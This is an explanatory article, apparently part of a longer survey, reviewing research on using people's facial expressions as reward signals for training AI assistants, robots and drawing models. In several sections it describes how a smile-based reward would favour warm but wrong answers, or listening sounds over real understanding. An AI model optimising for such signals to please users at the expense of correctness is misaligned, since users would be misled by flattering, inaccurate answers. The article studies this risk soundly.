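Students who thought a friend was watching the same film elsewhere smiled about as much as those who sat with a friend. They also smiled significantly more than students who had come alone, although students in both groups watched with no one else in the room. Reported happiness did not differ significantly between the groups, and it did not significantly predict how much individual students smiled. When Fridlund described the experiment to 24 other undergraduates, however, they predicted that the happiest students in each group would smile the most.

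Each group in the experiment had only 16 students, and each student gave a single rating of happiness for the whole film. A student who loved the comedy sketch but found the otters boring might have smiled a lot and given a middling rating. The results therefore show that imagined company affects smiling, but do not rule out an effect of feelings.

Other experiments suggest that company influences smiling. Fridlund, Sabini and colleagues (1990), in *Audience effects on solitary faces during imagery*, found that people smiled more when they imagined enjoying themselves with others than when they imagined doing so alone. *An Audience Effect on Smile Production in 10-Month-Old Infants* reports that babies' smiles also depended partly on whether they had an audience, apparently regardless of emotion.

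What people are watching also affects how much they smile. Fridlund cites an earlier experiment in which solitary viewers reported equal happiness after films of a monkey, a dog and the ocean. They smiled considerably at the animals but hardly at all at the ocean. A clear explanation of a spreadsheet formula may be more like the ocean film, pleasing the user without giving them anyone to smile at. If so, an assistant that chats about the user's weekend would get more smiles than one that only fixes the formula.

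### Faces made at a computer

People may treat a chatbot as company. Fridlund's examples of being social while alone include talking to dolls, houseplants and errant golf balls. An assistant gives people much more reason to react socially than these objects do, because it answers in polite sentences.

*Exploring Temporal Patterns in Classifying Frustrated and Delighted Smiles* (Hoque, McDuff and Picard, 2012) compared acted frustration with real frustration at a computer. For the acted version, 15 employees of a large company described a frustrating memory and a delightful one to an avatar pictured on a screen. The avatar encouraged them to show the feeling in their faces and voices.

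For the real version, 27 graduate students thought they were testing a web form, which the researchers had designed to be infuriating. It rejected entries for breaking unstated rules, blocked copying and pasting, and required students to solve nearly impossible CAPTCHAs. It also falsely told them that 94.5% of earlier participants had finished in under two minutes, then asked them to explain to the camera why they had not. Afterwards, the students watched a video of a laughing baby and described a funny memory.

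Close to 90% of people did not smile when they acted frustration, but close to 90% did when they were really frustrated. The researchers also trained software to sort clips into frustration, delight and a neutral state by face and voice. The best version correctly sorted 88% of the acted clips but only 48% of the real ones.

Almost all the students also smiled when they were delighted. The likelihood ratio for a smile was therefore close to 1, so a smile was almost no help in telling which state a student was in. A system that rewarded smiles would have treated the broken form as a success.

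The study was small, with 24 usable clips of frustration, and most of the students were men. Speaking to a camera may also have made them more polite. But politeness toward the camera cannot fully explain the smiles, because the silent footage of students struggling with the form contained another 20. Hoque and colleagues suggest that people may also smile to cope with frustration.

They also noticed that many people felt awkward the first time they had to speak to the camera, and laughed with embarrassment whatever the question was meant to make them feel. This problem would affect any new camera feature, so a developer would do well to discard the first few reactions from each user.

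### Differences between cultures and between people

Gallant and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of how people in different cultures produce facial expressions. They found that spontaneous expressions were largely similar, especially for happiness, sadness and fear, while posed expressions varied more. For posed expressions, *The expression of awe* (2026) reports a 63% overlap in facial movements among students from five countries who imagined suddenly coming upon a large waterfall.

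Spontaneous facial expressions still differed across cultures in strength and frequency. In one experiment described by Gallant and colleagues, Japanese and American students watched stressful films. When a high-status experimenter was present, the Japanese students smiled to hide their feelings, while the Americans kept the same expressions as before. At the 2004 Olympics, athletes from different cultures reacted similarly at the moment of winning or losing, but within a few seconds those from collectivist cultures, which emphasise the group over the individual, tended to mask their reactions more. This suggests that the start of a reaction may be easier to compare across countries than what follows.

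Two other studies in the review are closer to everyday computer use. One recorded 740,984 people in 12 countries as they watched video advertisements, and found that people in individualist countries furrowed their brows more. In the other, 81 eight-year-old boys played a computer game. Chinese boys smiled more intensely when they played in a team than when they played alone, but Dutch boys did not. So the effect of company that Fridlund found may depend on culture.

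Cowen's 2024 study found that many facial movements accompanied similar feelings in Japan and the other regions but differed in intensity. Fainter smiles in one country therefore do not necessarily mean that users there are less satisfied, and a reward model trained on users worldwide would have to allow for such differences.

Hoque and colleagues also found differences between individuals when they plotted each student's smiles over time. Some students smiled much more strongly when they were delighted than when they were frustrated. Others began their complaints about the form with a big social smile and then stopped smiling. One student's smiles looked much the same whether delighted or frustrated. These patterns were not visible in the average over all the students.

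### What timing, context and personal baselines add

Defenders of reading feelings from faces argue that software can use more information than the presence of a smile, and that a signal can be useful without being perfect. They need not believe that every smile means happiness. Keltner and Cordaro, who support basic emotion theory, have written that no set of facial movements corresponds one-to-one with an emotion. The 2024 study *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* gives the defence some support. It found 28 dimensions of facial movement that people associated with distinct meanings, and people in all six countries distinguished concentration from anger. That distinction would help software interpret a spreadsheet user's frown, provided that people who look as if they are concentrating usually are.

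The timing of a smile can help distinguish delight from frustration. Hoque and colleagues took 34 clips from the silent footage, 20 of frustrated smiles from students filling in the form and 14 of delighted smiles from students watching the baby video. The delighted smiles lasted longer (13.8 seconds on average, against 7.5) and were stronger (76 out of 100 on average, against 47), and in several students they built up gradually. The best classifier used the sequence of measurements over time and classified 92% of the clips correctly. Ten people who watched the same clips without sound averaged 69%. They recognised 84% of the delighted smiles but only 54% of the frustrated ones.

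This result shows that software can pick up differences that people miss, but timing alone probably contributes less than it suggests. A simpler classifier that averaged the measurements over each clip scored 85%, so using the full sequence improved the result by only two or three clips. The students were also typing in one condition and watching a video in the other, so the software may have partly learned to recognise the activity. The best classifier identified all 20 frustrated smiles correctly, but with only 20 clips, the true error rate could still be as high as about 14%.

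Rules about timing may not transfer between settings either. Frank, Ekman and Friesen (1993) say smiles of enjoyment last between half a second and four seconds, much shorter than the delighted smiles in Hoque and colleagues' clips. Part of the gap may come from measurement, since Hoque and colleagues timed each smile until the lips returned to neutral. Frank and colleagues considered the raised cheeks of the Duchenne smile the best-documented sign of enjoyment, but Hoque and colleagues cite a study in which preschool children showed this sign more after failing at a task than after succeeding. A developer would have to learn the useful cues from people using the product.

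Context helps people interpret faces and could help software too. In the study of actors' photographs, viewers judged the same faces differently when they also read the scenario. An assistant has the text of the conversation, and may know whether the user's code ran or the user had to repeat the question. A smile just after a third failed attempt probably does not indicate satisfaction. But if the conversation already makes the user's opinion clear, the camera adds little. A developer should therefore check how much better the system performs with both the face and the text than with the text alone.

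If the cues are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. In the earlier example, a smile with a ratio of 1.5 raised the chance of satisfaction from 60% to 69%. If the smile's timing and the context each added a ratio of 2, the combined ratio would be 6, and the chance would rise to 90%. Real cues overlap, so the gain would usually be smaller. For example, a user who smiles to be polite may also do it at the point in the conversation where a polite smile is expected.

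Personal baselines could help as much as timing. Suppose a reserved user smiles at 8% of satisfying answers and 2% of unsatisfying ones, while a cheerful user smiles at 62% of satisfying answers and 55% of unsatisfying ones. If 60% of answers satisfy each user, a smile raises the chance of satisfaction to 86% for the reserved user but only to 63% for the cheerful one. A system that gave every smile equal weight would learn mostly from the cheerful user, whose smiles are much weaker evidence of satisfaction.

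To estimate those rates, however, the system has to know which answers satisfied each person, and most users rarely rate anything. Some software subtracts a person's resting face, which corrects for how the face looks at rest but not for how readily the person smiles. A developer could ask a small group of volunteers to rate answers often and use their data to estimate the rates for similar users. The estimates would be least reliable for people whose facial reactions differ from those of everyone in the group.

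## Testing whether reactions follow the quality of the answer

Better timing and personal baselines can make a smile stronger evidence that a user is satisfied, but a satisfied user may still have received a wrong answer. Before training an assistant on facial reactions, a developer should test whether those reactions differ between correct and wrong answers, and how that difference compares in size with the effect of the answer's wording.

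### A two-by-two test

The developer prepares four versions of each answer: correct and warm, wrong and warm, correct and plain, and wrong and plain. For the spreadsheet question, the correct versions repair the formula, and the wrong versions give one that runs without an error message but adds up the wrong column. The warm versions add that the user's mistake catches everybody, and the plain versions have a neutral sentence of the same length instead.

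Every user sees all four kinds of answer but only one version for each question, because a second version would reveal the error. The developer randomises the order and tells users at the end which answers were wrong. After some answers, users also say whether they think the answer was correct. Asking every time might change the result, since people who are about to give a verdict may feel less need to show it on their faces.

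Suppose the test produced these mean smile scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. The numbers are invented.

| | Warm | Plain | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Wrong | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.41 | 0.21 | |

Correct answers score 0.02 higher than wrong ones on average, and warm answers score 0.20 higher than plain ones. Tone therefore affects the facial reaction score ten times as much as correctness does. A reward based on these scores would rank a wrong, warm answer (0.40) far above a correct, plain one (0.22).

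The scores contain some information about correctness, because the correct answer scores higher whenever both answers have the same tone. A developer could use that information by comparing only answers that match in tone. This is easy in an experiment but harder in a product, where answers also differ in length, layout and humour, any of which might affect the user's expression.

The test also has to be large enough, because a small pilot could easily miss a real effect of correctness. If the scores for single answers had a standard deviation of 0.25, about 25 reactions to warm answers and 25 to plain ones would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect of tone at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting the effect of correctness would take about 2,450 reactions to correct answers and as many to incorrect ones, because an effect one-tenth the size needs a hundred times as much data.

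### Controls

The software should measure the user's resting face just before each answer appears and subtract that measurement from the reaction. Comparing the same user's reactions to different answers also guards against differences in expressiveness between users. For example, Vail, Wiebe and Lester (2016) found that women made one lower-face movement significantly more than men during tutoring, although the two groups began with similar knowledge, confidence and personality profiles.

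**Scrambled pairing.** For each user, the developer shuffles which answer goes with which recording, then refits the reaction mapping. The developer repeats this perhaps 1,000 times and compares the results with those from the true pairing. If the true pairing predicts correctness no better than most of the shuffled ones, the mapping has probably learned something about the users or the session, such as that people smile less as they get tired.

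**New users.** The mapping should also work on people whose faces the developer did not use to build it. *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026) set this test using webcam recordings of 45 people watching videos, most of which showed a robot or a person failing at something. The organisers trained a neural network on 36 of the people, then tested whether it could tell from the other nine people's faces if each video contained a failure. Its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to videos with and without a failure, was 50.4%, and guessing would score 50%. Ordinary accuracy would have been misleading, because software that always answered "failure" would have been right about 87% of the time. Three teams entered the challenge, and each beat the organisers' network on at least one task, so 50.4% is not the best that software can do.

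**New topics.** A mapping from facial reactions to answer quality that was fitted to spreadsheet questions should be tested on questions about cooking or travel before anyone relies on it there. Faces may carry over to new topics better than words do. *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (Janssens, De Bock and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison of two tasks with robots, which suggested that non-verbal signs of emotion generalize between tasks better than what people say.

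In a delayed check, the developer finds out a day or a week later whether the answer worked, for example by checking whether the spreadsheet total is right or whether the user came back with the same question. Of the controls, this is the closest to answer quality, because it doesn't depend on what the user believed while reading. It may also show that the developer recorded the face too early. Someone who pastes in a formula and gets the same error message has a reason to frown only then, but by that point the developer can detect the failure from the error message without a camera.

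### Errors that users do not notice

Since users cannot react to errors they miss, a facial reaction can follow perceived quality at best. A little algebra shows how much this matters. Let *d* be the share of wrong answers that users think are wrong, and *f* the share of correct answers that they think are wrong. Let Δ be the amount by which the smile score falls when a user thinks an answer is wrong. If correctness affects the face only through what the user believes, then:

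mean score for correct answers − mean score for wrong answers = (*d* − *f*) × Δ

The difference of 0.02 in the invented example could arise in several ways. Users might recognise 25% of the wrong answers, doubt 5% of the correct ones, and smile 0.10 less (Δ) when they think an answer is wrong. Or they might judge every answer correctly but smile only 0.02 less at the wrong ones. Asking users whether the answer seemed correct distinguishes these cases. In the first case, better face-reading software would not help the developer find the errors that users had missed.

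If users cannot tell right answers from wrong ones at all, *d* equals *f* and the difference is zero, however many reactions the developer pools. The difference is negative if users doubt correct answers more often than wrong ones, as they might on a subject where most people believe a myth. If they doubted 40% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones, with Δ at 0.10, the wrong answers would score 0.03 higher.

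Modern assistants make errors that are hard to see. Chang and colleagues, who studied gaze and mouse movement, asked people to question chatbots about topics they had heard of but did not know well. They note that widely used models seldom make errors that are obvious to such users. Later, they told people judging the factual accuracy of a small model's answers to search the internet, because the errors were difficult to spot at first glance.

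Confident wording can also delay a reaction. Cuadra, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Look at Me When I Talk to You*, filmed people using Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. They observed that Alexa gave wrong answers as definitively as right ones, so people took longer to realise something had gone wrong. But a German user who asked about the weather in Dortmund reacted within a fraction of a second. He was satisfied when Alexa named the right city, then dissatisfied when it gave the temperature in Fahrenheit.

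A developer could improve the signal by using reactions only from people who can judge the answers, such as experienced programmers reading code. For them, *d* would be high and *f* low. The developer would need some other evidence of who those people are, and would have fewer reactions to pool.

### Errors that users notice but do not show

A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no study that compared users' facial expressions with the correctness of a language model's written answers. Developers of recent face-reading assistants have tested other qualities. For *Sympatheia* (2026), a voice assistant that adapts to the user's emotions, ten people acted out emotions while asking neutral questions, and the replies were rated on how well they supported and empathised with the user. The closest evidence on errors comes from voice assistants and robots.

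Cuadra and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of correctness. Their 21 participants asked Alexa whatever they liked, and the researchers cut the recordings into clips of people hearing 597 correct answers and 458 wrong ones. Some of the errors were obvious, such as Alexa spelling "salmon" when asked to spell "seven". Online workers then watched silent, reduced-resolution clips of up to 12 seconds and guessed whether the person had got what they wanted.

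The workers were right in 1,510 of 2,875 judgements, or 52.5%, which was not significantly better than chance at the 5% level. They thought the person had got what they wanted in 52% of the clips with correct answers and 47% of those with wrong ones. If that difference is real, a developer would need about 1,400 independent judgements of each answer to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Sound, longer clips or a mapping fitted to each person might improve these results. Cuadra and colleagues noticed that reactions were more consistent within one person than between people.

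Those results don't show whether the users had noticed the errors. Janssens and colleagues checked this directly in a study where 40 people each had six scripted conversations about recipes with a robot. The robot sometimes interrupted, made irrelevant comments, or gave too much or too little information. After replying to each thing the robot said, participants pressed a button to record whether the robot seemed to have made a mistake. They marked 27% of about 2,600 exchanges as mistakes.

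The researchers then trained software to predict the button presses from video of the participants' faces. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that the software gives a randomly chosen mistake a higher score than a randomly chosen normal exchange. The best version reached 0.48, and guessing at random would give 0.5. The same method reached 0.78 on short clips of people looking obviously confused, so the software could recognise clear expressions.

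Human raters did little better. Seventeen of them watched 20 silent clips, six of which the participants had marked as mistakes, and were right 56% of the time on average, while calling every clip normal would have been right 70% of the time. The raters also agreed with one another no more than expected by chance. Users in these conversations knew something was wrong, but their faces apparently did not show it, so pooling more of the same reactions would not have produced a useful reward.

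The setting may have made participants less expressive. Janssens and colleagues suggest that the button could have replaced other ways of showing displeasure, and that people may have stopped reacting because the robot never responded. The mistakes also had no consequences for participants, and a user who needs a correct spreadsheet for a tax return might react more.

Cao, Parreira and colleagues (2025), in *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge*, collected 16 hours of conversations in which 42 people talked to a robot or a voice assistant powered by language models. Coders found 414 errors, such as interrupting the user, failing to respond or saying something inappropriate, and noted that users did not react to every error. The organisers' software combined facial movements with head position, voice and words. In 20 test sessions, it detected 40% of the errors and raised 163 false alarms, about eight per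 session, though two teams later did better.

Janssens and colleagues describe a more encouraging experiment, in which a robot guided people through building with Lego. Software detected the robot's technical failures from people's head and shoulder movements with an AUC of up to 0.66, although it worked less well on people it had not been trained on. Facial reactions might therefore be more useful when a failure is visible and interrupts what the user is doing than when it is a false statement in a paragraph.

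Users might also become more expressive if they knew the assistant was tracking their faces. Cuadra and colleagues cite a study in which people nodded more when they knew a robot could recognise nods. This could strengthen the signal, but users would be giving some of the feedback on purpose.

### Gaze and mouse movement

Chang and colleagues tested different signals that a computer can collect while someone reads an answer. Fifty-nine online workers completed 1,336 tasks. In each task, a worker chose a topic and asked at least three questions about it. In 695 of the tasks, two chatbots answered side by side and the worker chose the better answer. In the other 641, one chatbot answered and the worker compared each answer with the previous one. About ten times a second, software recorded the position of the mouse and used the webcam to estimate where on the page the worker was looking.

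The researchers tried to predict which of two side-by-side answers each worker preferred. A model given only the text was right 55% of the time. Adding features such as how long the worker spent on each answer and how far down they read raised its accuracy to 64%. Workers tended to prefer the answer they had read further into.

The researchers then used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models. Another model, GPT-4.1 mini, scored their answers from 1 to 10 before and after this training.

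| Source of the preferences | Correct predictions | Gain in score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 55% | 0.12 |
| Mouse and gaze | 64% | 0.19 |
| Mouse without gaze | 63% | 0.35 |
| Gaze without mouse | 61% | 0.11 |
| Workers' stated preferences | – | 0.11 |

The largest gain came from mouse data without gaze, even though adding gaze made the predictions slightly more accurate. Chang and colleagues suspect that the combined model had learned noise in the gaze data. So the signal that predicts preferences most accurately does not necessarily make the best training data. The low gain from stated preferences cannot be compared fairly with the others, because the training method gave extra weight to confident predictions and the workers' choices had no confidence values.

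The 64% figure may be too high. The researchers selected the 50 most useful features from all the data, including the comparisons they later used to test the predictions. A version that used every feature, and so avoided this problem, scored 61%. The busiest 27 workers completed 80% of the tasks, so a developer should repeat the test on new users.

The study measured preference, a form of perceived quality. A small check gives limited evidence about correctness. Workers searched for evidence on a claim in each of about 60 answers from a model trained on mouse and gaze data, and from the same model before that training. They rated the trained model significantly higher overall. It also scored higher on factual accuracy, but that difference was not statistically significant.

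None of these measurements includes facial expression, although Chang and colleagues expect future assistants to use it. Gaze shows which passage a user is reading, and mouse movement shows where they scroll or point, but neither shows whether a user who rereads a paragraph is enjoying it or struggling with it. A facial reaction might distinguish enjoyment from struggle, but it doesn't show which sentence caused it. A webcam could record both gaze and expression, so software could match a frown to the paragraph the user was looking at.

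It would still be sensible to start with mouse data, because it needs no camera and produced the largest gain in the study. It is less useful for short answers, which users can read without scrolling. Gaze contributed more to the predictions for those answers, and facial reactions might help there too.

### Manner alone can move the face

The two-by-two example assumed that tone has a large effect. An experiment with a robot suggests that manner can have a large effect on facial scores. In *A Robot That Listens* (Tran, Cha and Jeong, 2025), a robot asked people nine personal questions, such as what their perfect day would be. Three groups of 20 people each spoke with a different version of the robot. The first version only asked the questions. The second also made small listening sounds while people spoke, such as "uh-huh", "oh wow" or "oh no". The third made the same sounds and then responded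 to each answer with a sympathetic paraphrase written by GPT-4o.

Commercial software scored the participants' facial engagement from 0 to 100, and participants rated how well the robot had listened on a four-point scale.

| Robot's behaviour | Median facial engagement | Mean rating for listening |
|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 17 | 2.45 |
| Questions and listening sounds | 44 | 2.60 |
| Questions, listening sounds and paraphrases | 43 | 3.40 |

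The listening sounds, such as "uh-huh", more than doubled the facial score but did not significantly change people's ratings of how well the robot had listened. The paraphrases significantly improved those ratings but did not change the facial score. A developer who rewarded facial engagement would have kept the listening sounds and seen no reason to add the paraphrases that made people feel heard.

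The engagement score combines smiles with movements such as frowns, wrinkled noses and open mouths, so it measures expressiveness, and a higher score doesn't show that people were happier. People in the two groups with listening sounds also tended to say more, and talking opens the mouth, which may explain part of the increase. The robot asked for personal stories and gave no factual answers, so the experiment didn't test how the effect of manner compares with that of correctness.

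### Frowns and learning

The two-by-two test could use frowns instead of smiles, assuming that a bad answer makes people frown. But people may also frown because they are thinking through a difficulty. Charles Darwin wrote in 1872 that a person deep in thought keeps a smooth brow until some obstacle interrupts the reasoning. *Confusion* (D'Mello and Graesser, 2014) reviews studies that support this connection, many of which used AutoTutor, a program that teaches through conversation.

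In one study, seven learners said aloud what they were feeling while they worked with AutoTutor, and coders scored their faces using FACS. Confusion was associated with a lowered brow (AU4), tightened eyelids (AU7) and the two together, and more weakly with the smile movement (AU12). A second study, of 28 learners, confirmed the link with the brow and eyelids but not with smiling.

Confused people seldom say so, which supports using a camera. Among 1,167 replies that learners typed to AutoTutor, D'Mello and Graesser found only one in which the learner said they were confused. Video of the same sessions showed many emotional episodes.

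Confusion can follow a bad answer, but it can also accompany learning. Learners reported more confusion when a computer tutor told them that their correct responses were wrong. D'Mello and Graesser describe an analysis of physics tutoring in which students rarely learned a concept unless they had first got stuck, whatever explanation the tutor gave. *Confusion can be beneficial for learning* (2014) tested a theory that confusion helps learning only when it arises from a suitable challenge and the learner manages and resolves it.

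Another experiment linked resolving confusion to better comprehension. People studied how devices such as doorbells and toasters work, then tried to explain a breakdown. Afterwards, they watched video of their own faces and marked how confused they had been from second to second. People whose confusion rose, stayed high for a while and then fell did significantly better on a later comprehension test than people whose confusion kept rising slowly. This doesn't prove that the confusion helped, because more able learners may simply have been better at both resolving confusion and taking the test.

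Cloude and colleagues (2024) call the evidence on confusion, frustration and learning inconclusive. They cite a review of 39 studies in which confusion rarely turned into frustration, contrary to an important assumption in D'Mello and Graesser's theory. *The Confrustion Constellation* describes work that merges confusion and frustration into one state because they behave so similarly.

The meaning of a lowered brow (AU4) may also depend on what the user already knows. *How Do Different Levels of AU4 Impact Metacognitive Monitoring During Learning* studied 40 college students judging their own understanding. Among students who frequently checked their understanding, those with high pretest scores judged it most accurately when they lowered their brows little, while those with low scores were more accurate when they lowered their brows a lot. A reward signal with a fixed penalty for AU4 would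 not account for this difference.

A relaxed face can be just as ambiguous. *The Automatic Detection of Cognition Using EEG and Facial Expressions* describes an AutoTutor study in which facial movements distinguished confusion, delight and frustration, but not boredom, from a neutral state. The faces of a student who has understood everything and one who has stopped paying attention might therefore get the same score.

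For a tutoring product, a developer should record whether the frown goes away and test what the student remembers a week later. A spreadsheet user who only wants a working formula gains little from puzzling over the explanation, so a frown at it is more likely to indicate a real fault. The same assistant serves both kinds of user, so its developer can't decide whether a frown should lower the reward unless the assistant can tell which kind of user is frowning.

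### When liking is the goal

Facial reactions have a better record in advertising. Daniel McDuff and colleagues recorded people through their webcams as they watched advertisements and found that facial reactions helped predict whether viewers liked the ads. Cuadra and colleagues mention that researchers have used collections of facial expressions to evaluate advertisements and political branding.

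Advertisers who want to know whether people like an advertisement have an easier problem than developers who want correct answers. Viewers don't need to notice errors or have any expertise, because the advertiser wants to measure their enjoyment. If a warmer tone makes viewers smile more, that is useful information, since they may like the warmer advertisement better.

A user who asks for a joke, a bedtime story or a funny birthday message wants a pleasant result, so a smile is fairly direct evidence of success. The developer should still check the smiles against ratings from some of the users, because people may smile politely at a bad joke. For these requests, that check can replace the test of correct and wrong answers.

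## Turning reactions into reward

Even if tests show that users' facial reactions carry some information about an assistant's answers, the developer still needs a way to turn video of a face into a number for training. The developer must decide what reward to assign to a frown and which sentence the user was reacting to. Researchers have tried several approaches since the 2000s, mostly with robots and simple games.

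### The formal problem

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process. At each step the system is in a state *s*, takes an action *a*, moves to a new state *s*′ with probability *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) and receives a reward *r*. For an assistant, the state could be the conversation so far and the action could be the next answer. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return:

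E[*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …]

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

Normally the developer writes the reward function. Cui and colleagues replace it with *R*ᴴ, the reward function of a person H, which the system never observes. The system observes only the person's reactions. An observation function, Ξ, gives the probability of each reaction, given what the system has done and what the person wants. The full problem is

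⟨*S*, *A*, *T*, *R*ᴴ, *X*ᴴ, Ξ, *d*₀, γ⟩

where *S* and *A* are the possible states and actions, *X*ᴴ is the set of possible observations, and *d*₀ gives the probabilities of the starting states. The system has to maximise the return under *R*ᴴ.

Unlike the simplest designs, which use the smile itself as the reward, this formulation treats it as evidence of the reward. Suppose a user laughs because the repaired formula gives a six-person company a payroll of nine trillion dollars. A system that maximises smiles would make such answers more common, but one that solved Cui and colleagues' problem would have to infer that the user was laughing at a mistake.

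Nobody can write down Ξ for real people, so a developer has to assume a rule for reading reactions or learn a reaction mapping from cases where the reward is already known.

### Fixed rules

The simplest rule gives +1 for a smile and −1 for a frown. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) describes an early experiment of this kind by Broekens (2007). Software converted a person's expressions into fixed numbers and added them to a robot's usual task reward. The robot learned significantly faster than one without this extra reward, but the person had to wear nine stickers to help the software read their face.

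Gordon, Spaulding and colleagues (2016), in *Affective Personalization of a Social Robot Tutor for Children's Second Language Skills*, took a fixed rule into three preschool classrooms. Over two months, children aged three to five played a tablet game that taught Spanish words, with a furry robot the size of a teddy bear as their teammate. After each task the robot chose one of seven responses, including an excited cheer, a yawn and no response at all. Commercial software estimated the child's valence (how pleasant the child's feelings seemed, from −100 to 100) and engagement (from 0 to 100). The reward was:

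*r* = 0.4 × (valence + 100)/2 + 0.6 × engagement

One point of engagement therefore counted as much as three points of valence.

The analysis included 18 of the 34 children who took part. The robot adapted its responses to the reward for nine of them and kept its initial policy for the other nine. Between the first and last sessions, the children's valence rose by 7 points with the adaptive robot and fell by 18 with the other, a significant difference. This suggests that a robot can learn from children's faces how to please them. But valence was part of the reward, and Gordon and colleagues did not report whether the children with the adaptive robot learned more Spanish.

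When the robot yawned, valence rose and engagement fell, so their weights determined whether a yawn counted as a good response. The software never detected a child in a lasting negative mood, so the robot could not learn what to do for an unhappy child.

In *Face valuing*, Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton (2016) let the system learn what expressions meant. A simulated gripper had to choose the grip its user wanted for each object. When it chose wrongly, the user pressed a button, which gave a reward of −5 and sent the gripper back to the start. The system learned which positions of the user's eyebrows and mouth tended to precede a button press. In a test with five grips and a new object every time, it learned to try one grip after another until the user looked pleased. It needed an average of 137 presses over 15 objects, compared with 624 for a system without facial input.

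All these data came from one well-trained user, whom the researchers had asked to make clear, repeatable expressions. The comparison also favored the system with a camera, because the one without gained little from past experience with other objects. But the experiment does suggest that facial reactions could reduce the need for explicit feedback without replacing it.

### Smiles at drawings

Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018), in *Learning via social awareness*, checked what facial expressions meant before using them as a reward. In a pilot, seven people rated 30 drawings by Sketch RNN, a neural network that sketches animals and everyday objects, while software scored their expressions. Ratings correlated positively with contentment (0.58) and amusement (0.55), which involve smiling, and negatively with concentration (−0.58) and sadness (−0.41), which involve frowning. These figures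 are rough because there were only 30 drawings, and the true correlation for contentment could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8.

The researchers then recorded 28 people's reactions to 334 sketches and measured each expression relative to that person's average. Training used these recordings as follows:

1. Sketch RNN makes each drawing from a list of 128 numbers. One new network learned to predict viewers' expressions from that list.
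2. Another network learned to adjust the list so that the predicted amusement and contentment rose and the predicted concentration and sadness fell.
3. Sketch RNN drew from the adjusted list.

The network that predicts expressions is a reward model, so the researchers did not need a human viewer for every drawing during training.

In a double-blind test with 76 people, the new drawings produced significantly more amusement and less sadness than the originals. In another, 79 people compared pairs of drawings and preferred the new ones 2,843 times to 1,770, or 62% of the time. This is the strongest evidence that training on facial reactions can produce things that people also say they prefer.

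The method worked even though viewers often smiled for reasons other than the quality of the sketch. Some smiled at the idea of an AI drawing or at their own image on the screen, and one smiled broadly at a scribble. These smiles may have largely averaged out, if they were about as common for good sketches as for bad ones. The new crabs and rhinoceroses looked more realistic than the old ones. The new cats had larger, smiling faces with whiskers, which could make viewers smile even if the drawings were no better.

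### Learning the mapping from key presses

Li and colleagues collected data for mapping facial reactions to reward at a science museum in Amsterdam. Visitors trained a computer-controlled Mario, the video game character, by pressing one key for approval and another for disapproval. Of 561 participants, 498 provided usable data. The researchers then used software to predict which key a person had pressed from the two seconds of video around each key press. They tested it on people whose faces were not in its training data.

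Some participants were told that their facial expressions would help train Mario, although only their key presses did. Some participants also saw a leaderboard that compared their Mario with those of family or friends in the same room.

| Condition | Usable participants | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Keys only | 109 | 66% |
| Told to use their faces too | 100 | 70% |
| Leaderboard | 135 | 73% |
| Leaderboard and told to use their faces | 154 | 78% |

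Guessing would be right about half the time. Telling people to use their faces made them exaggerate, which helped the software but turned some of the reactions into explicit feedback. The leaderboard is more encouraging for a developer who wants spontaneous reactions, because it made faces easier to read without instructions. This may be because people react more when they care about the result.

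Li and colleagues tested Mario's learning from faces only in simulation. They replayed the recorded games, replaced each key press with the software's guess from the person's face, and tested how well the resulting policy played. In the first three conditions, it did only slightly better than a policy trained on random feedback. In the fourth, it scored around 10 points, compared with around 20 when the simulation used the correct keys.

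The simulation made the task easier than it would be in a product. The software examined faces only when a person had given a judgement, so it never had to determine whether a face was reacting to Mario at all. But the simulation also had a disadvantage, because the recorded games came from a Mario that had learned from the real key presses, and the new policy could not change what happened in them.

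The guesses also didn't record how strong each judgement was. The original system combined key presses into weighted scores, and the Mario agent trained on those scores recovered from a slump midway through training. It did not recover when trained on plain approval or disapproval, even when every judgement was correct. Li and colleagues therefore suggest predicting a number from the face instead of a yes or no.

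### Learning the mapping from people with money at stake

Pressing approval keys takes effort, and people who do it know they are teaching. Cui and colleagues instead used payments to label facial reactions without asking viewers for judgements. Seventeen people, mostly computer science students, watched a simulated taxi drive around a grid. The viewers earned $6 for each passenger it picked up, and lost $1 when it hit a roadblock and $5 when it hit a parked car. The researchers assumed that viewers wanted the taxi to make money, so they used these amounts as reward labels for the videos of viewers' faces.

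Before training any software, six of the researchers tried the task themselves. They watched the viewers' faces beside a map that showed each object only as a coloured square, then ranked the three kinds of object by value. They averaged 0.21 on Kendall's τ, which is 1 for the correct order, −1 for the reverse, and 0 on average for guesses. One reached 0.57, the only score significantly better than chance after correcting for the number of tests. The faces evidently contained useful information, but most of the researchers could extract little of it.

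Smiles were common but had no strong link to either good or bad events. Frowns tended to accompany bad events, while nods tended to accompany good ones. A reward of +1 for each smile would therefore have taught the taxi little, even though rewarding smiles improved the sketches. A developer cannot assume that a reward rule that works in one product will work in another.

Cui and colleagues' reaction mapping takes in action units and head movements and gives a probability for each of the three rewards. They trained it to minimise

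*L* = *L*₃ + 2*L*₂ + *L*g

where *L*₃ penalises errors about which of the three rewards occurred, *L*₂ penalises confusing gains with losses, and *L*g penalises failures to recognise gestures that two of the researchers had marked in the videos. The mapping had no information about the taxi's position or actions, so that it could be used for other tasks.

Single predictions were unreliable, so the researchers combined them using Bayes' rule. There are six ways to match three objects to three rewards. If *m* is one of these, *q* is an event and *x* is the viewer's reaction, then:

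P(*m* | *q*, *x*) ∝ P(*q* | *x*, *m*) × P(*m*)

Suppose the taxi reaches a blue square, and the mapping uses the viewer's face to assign a probability of 50% to a gain of $6, 30% to a loss of $1 and 20% to a loss of $5. The estimated chance that blue squares are passengers rises from 33% to 50%. After three such reactions, it reaches 78% if the reactions are independent.

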